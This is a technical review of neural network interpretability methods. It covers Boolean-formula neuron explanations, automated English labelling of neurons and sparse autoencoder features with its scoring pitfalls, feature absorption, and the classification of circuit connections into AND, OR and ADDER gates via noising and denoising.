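The neuron for water that isn't blue supports the answer "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole made the network answer "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same images made the same mistake, which suggests that the bias comes from the data. A neuron that supports "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". This edit didn't work on the other networks.

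In a language inference model, one neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. Mu and Andreas took a test pair whose first sentence was "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the new version, but the model answered "contradiction".

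These examples are useful evidence because the formulas helped people find mistakes they could check, but there are only a few examples. One reviewer called them tantalizing but complained about the lack of large-scale measurement, and another asked how much the size and position of a pasted image matter. In response, Mu and Andreas varied both. A patch that was too small usually left the answer unchanged, the igloo worked quite reliably, and an edit meant to turn a street into a fire escape worked less often. Mu and Andreas gave no success rate over many pictures. An edit also changes the activations of many other neurons, so a changed answer is consistent with the formula but doesn't prove that the neuron it describes was responsible.

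### Longer formulas almost always score higher

The rise in IoU with formula length is weaker evidence than it seems. Raising the length limit can't lower the best score, because the search can still choose the shorter formula. With no limit, a formula could in principle match the neuron's mask almost exactly without helping a reader understand the neuron.

In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) compared single labels with three-concept formulas in four networks. The formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of neurons in every network. They proposed a different score, detection accuracy, which measures how often the neuron is active on what the explanation describes when an image contains it. By this measure, the single label was better for 56% of the neurons in ResNet-18 and 38% of those in AlexNet, an older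 image classifier. As formulas grew to ten concepts, IoU generally rose and detection accuracy generally fell.

But detection accuracy can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because it ignores everything the neuron responds to outside the concept. For the pets neuron, "dog" would get a perfect score. Makinwa and colleagues themselves found that when they chose formulas by this score, 85.5% of the neurons in ResNet-18 got a single label, and the explanations had a weaker link with the network's accuracy. They had more success using the score only to decide when to stop adding concepts, which left 245 of the 512 neurons with one label and gave the others formulas of varying length.

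A more direct check would be to find the formula on one set of images and score it on another, which Oikarinen and colleagues recommend for all neuron explanations. Mu and Andreas reported the IoU on the same images they used to find the formulas. Using separate images matters most for rare concepts. Scenes in Broden average only 38 images each, so a term like "bullring" may appear in a formula because of a few photographs.

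Researchers can also test whether the search finds the same formula when the images change. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a test that works with any labelling method. The test draws many random samples of the same size from the image collection, allowing repeats, and runs the search again on each. The label "water" is stable if the search returns it in 95 of 100 runs. If the search returns "water" in 40 runs and "river" in 35, a single normal search would give only one formula and not show that another was nearly as common.

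### Weaker activations

The usual mask keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, but the network also passes on the weaker ones. La Rosa and colleagues therefore sorted each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. The original search took about an hour per neuron, which would have been too slow. They instead estimated each formula's IoU from information that was quicker to compute, such as the size of the masks, and computed the exact value only for promising candidates. This cut the number of exact computations per neuron from about 40,000 to about 130.

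| range of activations | mean IoU | share of neurons with an unspecialised formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest activations have the highest IoU, but their formulas are nearly useless because most are combinations like "black OR blue OR grey" that fit almost any picture. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula for every range in untrained networks, and they call ranges with such formulas unspecialised.

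The high score comes from the size of the masks. A formula that is true everywhere has an IoU of 0.5 with a neuron active at a random half of all places, but only 0.005 with a neuron active at a random 0.5% of them. The language model of Mu and Andreas has a similar neuron, with an IoU of 0.586, whose purpose they described as unclear. Most sentence pairs probably satisfy its formula, which requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of a few words from the second. An IoU therefore means little without a comparison, and an untrained network provides a good one.

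In the other ranges, many neurons respond to something general when weakly active and to something more specific when strongly active. One neuron recognised streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had formulas about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless all its formulas were related. About 85% were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. Both figures depend on subjective judgments, but the gap is large enough to show that "this neuron detects X" is often true only above a certain level of activation.

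The choice of cut-off also affects which kinds of label are chosen. One successor, INVERT, uses no cut-off for the neuron. According to *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), INVERT builds formulas based on how well the neuron's activation separates images that fit from images that don't, so it doesn't need pixel masks either. Its score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fitting image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen non-fitting one. AUC isn't among the five measures that passed the checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. If only ten dog images and ten cat images out of 10,000 images activate a neuron, the label "dog" has an AUC of almost 1, although it misses half of the images the neuron responds to.

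### How often does beam search miss the best formula?

Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have become the best one. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this in 2020 and was told that checking every formula would be preferable but intractable. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, have since made it feasible for formulas of up to three concepts. For each partial formula, their program calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. It drops the partial formula if another is already certain to reach a higher IoU, so it can rule out billions of formulas without scoring them.

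With Broden's overlapping labels, beam search had returned a formula other than the optimal one for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, another image classifier. The optimal formulas had only slightly higher IoU. For the affected neurons in ResNet-18, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077. In most of these cases, however, the optimal formula used different concepts. Formulas with different concepts can therefore have almost the same score, which is a reason not to read much into the exact wording of either one.

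Some pairs of formulas even had identical scores. For one neuron, beam search found "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which the neuron would ignore under the first formula and respond to under the second. No image in the collection shows this combination, so only a new image could show which formula is right.

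The "optimal" formula is also guaranteed to have the highest IoU only among formulas that add one new concept at a time, and only for the given images, labels and cut-off. On Broden the program took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search, while faster versions of beam search took about two minutes.

### Formulas depend on the list of concepts

Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set". A neuron can score badly even if it responds perfectly to something, because nobody has labelled that thing. A NeurIPS reviewer made the same objection to Mu and Andreas's formulas. They replied that a second network could generate the labels for images, though people would still have to label examples to train it.

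In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built a system that lets the user enter any list of concepts. A segmentation model (a network that assigns every pixel to a concept) marks them in the images, and the usual search then finds the formulas. On a scene classifier, the system's formulas for the strongest activations had a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 using human labels.

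The two sources of labels led to similar scores but often to different explanations. For the strongest activations, the explanations shared only 56% of their labels. Some disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others come from errors by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

An unsuitable list of concepts can produce labels that score well but don't explain the network. La Rosa and Gilpin first probed a bird-species classifier using ordinary scenes and human labels. Among the best-matching labels for strong activations were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are several times higher than those of typical formulas in the scene classifier, but the network learned from bird photographs, and neither concept helps explain how it tells birds apart.

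The open system produced more relevant formulas from bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts. Participants in a 100-person study rated the relevance of these formulas at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for the formulas from ordinary scenes. Such ratings mainly measure whether an explanation is plausible.

Users can also add missing concepts to the list. One neuron in the scene classifier seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but the original labels included neither concept, so the search returned "trade name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search used them and the IoU rose. The search still determines the explanation, because it discards any suggestion that fits worse than what it already has, but it can only use concepts that someone has included in the list.

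### When a neuron is active and what it does

Even a formula with an IoU of 1 would describe only the circumstances in which the neuron is active. The search doesn't use the neuron's incoming weights, so the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" doesn't show that a blue detector inhibits the neuron. The neuron might respond to the brown and green of ponds and have no input about blue. To claim that components are connected as logic gates, a researcher has to examine the connections and intervene on them. Free-text labels, which have replaced formulas in much of the work on language models, have the same limitation when they are based only on what activates a neuron.

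Mu and Andreas warn that their formulas aren't causal proof that a network encodes a concept. They add that failing to find a formula for a concept doesn't prove the network lacks it, since the concept may be spread over several neurons or missing from the labels. A search that finds no neuron for a person's gender would therefore be weak evidence that the network ignores gender.

They also left open whether a simple classifier built on the formulas, instead of the neurons, could replace part of the network. That would be a demanding test, because any disagreement between a formula and its neuron could change the output. Formulas that cover 15% of a neuron's strong activations would probably fail it. Finding out what a neuron contributes requires intervening on the neuron itself. Bau and colleagues studied the causal role of single neurons in a follow-up to *Network Dissection* in September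 2020.

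## How are English labels for neurons and features written and scored?

A Boolean formula can use only the concepts on a fixed list, whereas a language model can write a label in any words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short English label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019. They also had GPT-4 score the labels, because there were too many to check by hand. Both models are now outdated, but most later methods still follow the same steps.

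### The labelling loop of 2023

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of teaching notes, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick out the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. GPT-4 reads these texts, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a label.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 sees only the label and some texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
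4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the label's score.

The correlation is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, and two labels compete to describe it:

| | The | dog | chased | the | puppy | home | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
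| predicted from "dogs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.96 |
| predicted from "the word 'dog'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The second label misses one of the two words that activate the neuron, yet it still scores above 0.8.

Few real labels did as well. OpenAI's announcement reports that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. Scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply when GPT-4 labelled neurons in larger models. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

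Bills and colleagues suspected that polysemantic neurons were part of the problem, so they also looked for directions that were easier to label. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the predictions made from that label. In layer 10, the average score rose from 0.147 for single neurons to 0.718 for these directions. Some of this gain comes from adjusting the directions to suit their labels.

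A stricter score measures how far GPT-2 XL's output shifts when the predicted activations replace the real ones. The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than inserting the neuron's average activation. This takes much more computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. But like the IoU of a formula, the correlation reflects only when the neuron is active, not how it affects the model's output.

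### Testing the best labels for errors

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. To find labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label, then placed each one in a sentence and checked whether the neuron responded. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label.

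The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of what the neurons responded to (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. The neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real labels contain information, but they are much less accurate than one would expect from scores above 0.8.

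The small scoring sample explains the gap. GPT-4's score for a neuron came from ten texts, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

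Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, choosing neurons by label, by how closely their activations tracked the concept, or at random.

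On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as changing random neurons did. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but neurons chosen by their activations did far better than both. So the layers contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the labels mostly did not identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so even a perfect label for one neuron might explain little of the model's behaviour.

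Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether other Italian dishes count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing labels.

### One neuron with several meanings

The texts that activate a neuron most also depend on where the researcher looks for them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took sentences from four collections and found the ten from each that most activated a given neuron in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Neuron 221 appeared to have a clear meaning in each of these three:

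| source of the sentences | what the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| questions on the website Quora | they ask what a song means |
| passages from Wikipedia | they begin with a date |
| novels | someone takes out an object |

To check that they weren't imagining these patterns, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were a neuron's top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, a large difference, though the study covered only 25 neurons. On average, they found 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

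The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which aren't expected to have a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction then tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other. A researcher who uses only one collection can't tell this resemblance from a real meaning, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections.

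Neuronpedia, a website that collects labels, shows disagreements like this. One neuron in GPT-2 small has four unscored labels there, including "numerical values related to sport scores or statistics", "Number that is smaller than the previous one" and "Phrases saying what something is".

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Because so many neurons are polysemantic, researchers now mostly label the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few items in a large stock of features. Given a list of activations a, it computes

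f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The first line, the encoder, produces a list f with thousands or even a million entries, nearly all of them zero. Each entry measures how active one feature is. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's fixed direction and adds the results to get â, an approximation of a. Training reduces the difference between a and â while keeping the number or total size of the active entries low. Researchers hope that each feature will then have one meaning. These features are learned approximations, not parts of the original model, so a correct label for a feature may still describe the model badly.

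In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the labelling loop to these features. They gave 40 short texts per feature to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200. Labels based only on the texts with the strongest activations were concise but often too narrow. Sampling evenly from weak to strong activations made some labels too broad to mean anything. The image neurons with different formulas for weak and strong activations pose the same problem.

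They also replaced simulation, the 2023 scoring method, with methods that need less compute. A typical feature is active on less than 0.01% of texts, so they reasoned that a label should above all help distinguish texts where the feature is active from texts where it isn't.

| method | what the scoring model does | what it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| simulation | predicts the activation at every token | mistakes about texts outside a small sample |
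| detection | judges whether a text activates the feature | which token is responsible |
| fuzzing | judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | the context that a common token needs |
| intervention | judges whether the label fits what the model writes when someone alters the feature | when the feature is active |

Intervention scoring is useful for features whose effects are simpler than their causes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because no simple description fits the texts that activate it.

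How demanding detection is depends on the inactive texts, and the research group EleutherAI pointed out that random ones are a weak test of whether a label is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds as many as 50 harder cases per feature, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. *From Input to Output* (2026) accepts a label for a feature's inputs only if it scores at least 0.8 both for covering the feature's activations and for rejecting borderline cases.

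A newer approach generates labels without reference to any texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe that direction in words. The trained model can label features it was not trained on. This approach is closely related to models that describe whole activations.

### How much do current scores reveal?

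Two researchers can score the same features and disagree about which ones score best. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels. Average scores looked fairly steady. For the small language model Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the ten best features under one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict, for both detection and simulation scores.

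Together, these choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed. If two papers report different scores for their autoencoders, the difference may therefore come from the scoring.

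A scorer can also pass some tests without reading the label. Chen examined stored fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, where the inactive examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks got 96.9% right, averaged over active and inactive examples, while the language models that read the labels got 83.8%. The rule relied on information about how many marks the inactive examples had, but a version without this information still got 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

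The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the difference, the counting rule fell to chance, but the Llama model's accuracy hardly changed. In a separate test on ordinary web text, predictions from the real labels had a modest correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 for shuffled labels, so the labels do help. Chen did not show that published rankings are wrong, and van der Ben and colleagues give the stronger reason to doubt them.

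A label can also accurately describe a feature that doesn't reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and often got label scores similar to those for trained models. A random transformer still receives different inputs for different words, which is probably enough to produce features that match single words. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. As with IoU, a high average score is hard to interpret without a random version for comparison.

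### Features that stay silent

Suppose an auditor finds a feature and the texts that activate it most strongly are all harmful requests. Before using it as an alarm, the auditor needs to know whether it responds to all harmful requests or only some. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked this for features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They used no labels, so a poor result could not be caused by a bad label.

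Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. The true share of features that miss at least half may be higher, since Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for real examples. Autoencoders with more features had lower sensitivity on average.

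### Feature absorption as a hidden AND NOT

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one reason a feature can be inactive on text that fits its label. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appears to mean "starts with S", and it identifies such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds only to forms of that word, is active instead.

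The autoencoder saves a feature by doing this. Let s be the direction that stands for "starts with S" and h the direction for everything else about "short". The model's activations on "short" then contain s + h, and the autoencoder can rebuild them in two ways:

| solution | feature | active on | direction it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| as expected | 6510 | words starting with S | s |
| as expected | 1085 | "short" | h |
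| with absorption | 6510 | words starting with S AND NOT "short" | s |
| with absorption | 1085 | "short" | s + h |

Both solutions give s + h for "short" and s for other S-words, so they are equally accurate, but the expected solution needs two active features for "short" while the absorbing one needs only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours absorption whenever one property always comes with another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives an example in which the autoencoder may learn one feature for "India" and another for "Asia except India".

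Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general property did not activate if the specific one was present.

The AND NOT exists only in the autoencoder. The language model can still name the first letter of "short". Ablating feature 1085 made the correct letter much less likely, but ablating it had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction. Feature 1085 was therefore carrying the information that feature 6510 appeared to represent.

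The labelling loop is unlikely to detect this problem. The texts that activate feature 6510 do contain S-words, so "starts with S" looks right, and few random texts contain "short", which would reveal the error. An accurate label would have to list every absorbed word as an exception. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, describes a feature that covers 95% of S-words and misses an arbitrary 5%. The harder counterexamples in recent scoring methods could expose absorption, but only if they include texts that activate the feature that absorbed the word. Feature 1085 might not count as similar enough to be included, because only a small part of its direction points towards "starts with S".

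Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it.

### Replacing part of a transformer with its labels

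If labels captured what the features do, predictions made from the labels should be able to replace the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tested this on one layer of neurons in Pythia-160M in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They first trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

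A language model then wrote a one-sentence label for every feature. Another model, Llama 3 8B, read each text with each label and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. Llama's ratings were far too high overall, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match how often each feature takes each value. They kept the 32 highest values, passed them through the transcoder's decoder and ran the rest of Pythia on the output. This required 327 million ratings for 10,000 texts.

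They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The intact model's loss was 3.19, equivalent to a typical probability of about 4%. They expressed the damage by comparing the altered model with earlier versions of Pythia from partway through training:

| change to the layer | loss similar to Pythia after |
|---|---|
| transcoder with its true activations | 25% of training |
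| all activations predicted from labels, rescaled | 10–15% of training |
| output set to zero | about the same as with labels |
| all activations predicted from labels, not rescaled | hardly any training |

Predicting the whole layer from its labels was therefore hardly better than deleting the layer's output. A more closely matched rescaling beat deletion, but it relies on information that isn't in the labels. Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing only some of the features. Replacing randomly chosen features did more harm than setting them to zero. Replacing those with the best detection scores did less harm, so the scores helped somewhat in finding better labels. An autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

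The labels lacked specificity, the share of inactive features that the predictions correctly mark as inactive. It averaged about 80%. At any token, 32,736 of the 32,768 features are inactive, so this produces about 6,500 false alarms alongside at most 32 correct activations. Even a specificity of 99% would produce more than 300 false alarms. The predictions would need a specificity of 99.9% to have no more false alarms than correct activations.

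Rescaling pushes most predictions to zero, which removes many false alarms but also some correct predictions. Llama 3 8B may be partly at fault, since it is a small model by current standards and might misread a good label. But even a perfect reader couldn't pick 32 features out of 32,768 using phrases like "words related to sports". Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the labelling model pairs of very similar features, so that each label distinguishes its feature from the other.

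## Can a circuit be described as a set of AND and OR gates?

Researchers often talk about circuits as if each detector were a gate. It is natural to say, for example, that the car detector in InceptionV1 responds to wheels AND windows. Olah and colleagues report finding circuits that implement AND, OR or XOR over high-level visual features. In one of their examples, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and facing right, and a later neuron responds to either. They call this "unioning over cases". Most people would write it as "left OR right", though the two pathways also inhibit each other, which makes the circuit a little like XOR.

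Judging by its positive weights, the car detector could be either an OR or an AND. One way to tell which is to remove one of the inputs and see how much of the detector's response remains. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a systematic method for sorting the connections in a language model's circuits.

### Gates defined by removing connections

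Chen and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and layers of neurons, and a connection carries the output of one component to another. They define three gates by what happens to a component's effect on the output when connections into it are removed:

- **AND:** the effect disappears if any one of the connections is removed.
- **OR:** the effect stays the same as long as at least one connection is left.
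- **ADDER:** every connection contributes its own share, so each removal reduces the effect.

They built a tiny transformer to illustrate this. Attention head A1 outputs 1, and so does A2, except in the ADDER version, where A2 outputs 1.5. A later function receives the sum of the two outputs, x.

| gate | function | both intact | A1 removed | A2 removed | both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
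| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Here, "true" means that a connection is intact, not that the input contains wheels or windows. The type of gate can therefore change with the input. For example, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND gate when a and b are both 1, because removing either one gives 0. When both are 3, it looks more like an ADDER, because its activation of 5 falls to 2 if one input is removed and to 0 if both are.

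### Noising and denoising

Researchers usually replace what a connection carries with what it would carry on a different prompt, rather than deleting the connection. In a standard task for GPT-2 small, the clean prompt mentions that Mary and John went to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Alice" in place of the second "John", so it no longer favors "Mary" as the next word.

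Noising starts from the clean prompt and inserts activations from the corrupted one. If the answer changes, the replaced activations were necessary for it. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer.

Chen and colleagues use a small imaginary circuit to show that the two tests find different things:

B1 = A1 AND A2

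B2 = A3 OR A4

C = B1 + B2

On the clean prompt every A is 1, so B1 and B2 are both 1 and C is 2. On the corrupted prompt everything is 0. Changing one connection at a time gives these results:

| connection changed | C after noising (starts at 2) | C after denoising (starts at 0) | found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to B1 | 1 | 0 | noising |
| A2 to B1 | 1 | 0 | noising |
| A3 to B2 | 2 | 1 | denoising |
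| A4 to B2 | 2 | 1 | denoising |
| B1 to C | 1 | 1 | both |
| B2 to C | 1 | 1 | both |

Corrupting A3 has no effect because A4 still keeps B2 on, so noising misses the OR gate. Restoring A1 has no effect because A2 is still corrupted, so denoising misses the AND gate. Both tests detect the inputs to a sum. A connection therefore belongs to an AND gate if only noising detects it, an OR gate if only denoising detects it, and an ADDER gate if both do.

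*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) had already explained why noising suits AND gates and denoising suits OR gates. Its example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the two words together raises the score for "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring either the head or the word "Peace" leaves the other corrupted. A researcher who used only denoising might conclude that the neuron alone produces the completion.

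### Backup paths and completeness

Most programs that search for circuits use noising alone. How much of an OR gate they find depends on how they search:

| program | how it searches | what it finds of an OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | tries removing connections one after another, and leaves out those that make little difference | one connection, depending on the order |
| EAP | estimates the effect of each connection while all others are intact | none |
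| EdgePruning | learns which connections to keep, adjusting all of them together | one connection, depending on the starting values |

A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's output and still omit a backup path. In the imaginary circuit, A1, A2 and A3 are enough to make C equal 2, as in the full model. But disabling those three to switch the behaviour off only lowers C to 1, because A4 keeps B2 on, so a complete circuit would also include A4.

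Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing a circuit from the model and checking how badly the rest performs. This test can also miss part of a circuit. Because B1 needs both A1 and A2, removing A1 is enough to disable it, so a circuit that lists A1 but not A2 can pass even though it wouldn't work by itself. Researchers therefore need to test both the circuit alone and the model without it.

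### What the gates looked like in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues sorted the connections of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. For AND gates, removing two connections shifted the probabilities about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two shifted them much more than removing one.

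Part of this result follows from the sorting. The OR group consists of connections that noising missed, so removing one should have little effect. The results for two connections are better evidence, because the sorting was based only on each connection's individual effect.

They also compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks. The other two tasks were to name a later year for the end of a war and to choose between "themselves" and "herself". Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising impaired the model more than removing one found with noising alone, so the combined method found more of the paths that mattered. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates altogether.

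When the circuits had to perform the task alone, the combined method generally did about as well as noising, and both did better than denoising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

If a search keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate, repeated searches should return different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. For EdgePruning circuits with 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, pairs found by noising differed in about 90 more connections than pairs found by the combined method. For ACDC the gap was 22, and for EAP it was 5. These figures don't show how much variation remained under the combined method. The combined version of EdgePruning also averages the results of two searches,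 which might reduce the variation even without OR gates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise reports that searches return circuits with different structures that work interchangeably.

The most interesting finding concerns what the gates connect. Earlier research had worked out what many attention heads do in this task. For example, name mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the name that appears twice. Chen and colleagues added these roles to the ACDC circuit:

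- **AND gates** mostly joined components with different roles. One head that continues repeated patterns needed input both from a head that detects duplicate words and from a head that looks at the previous word.
- **OR gates** almost always joined components with the same role, such as several pattern heads feeding one S-inhibition head. These seem to be backups for each other.
- **ADDER gates** often combined early and late layers. The final output, for example, added up the contributions of three name mover heads.

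This fits the everyday meanings of "and" and "or" well, but it comes from inspecting one circuit for one task. It would be more convincing if someone predicted the gates in a new circuit from the roles before testing them.

### Does every circuit reduce to these gates?

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. They base this on their definitions, but the definitions only describe three patterns and don't rule out others.

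Suppose a component needs any two of its three inputs. Corrupting one input on the clean prompt changes nothing, because the other two are enough. Restoring one input on the corrupted prompt also changes nothing, because one is not enough. Tests of single connections would therefore miss all three inputs in both directions. An OR over the three possible pairs describes the component correctly, but the model has no separate part for each pair.

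The three gates also don't include NOT, so removing a connection can only weaken the effect or leave it unchanged. Yet Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently push the model away from the right answer, so corrupting them improves its performance. An account without NOT cannot represent these heads. A circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to explain all of the model's performance.

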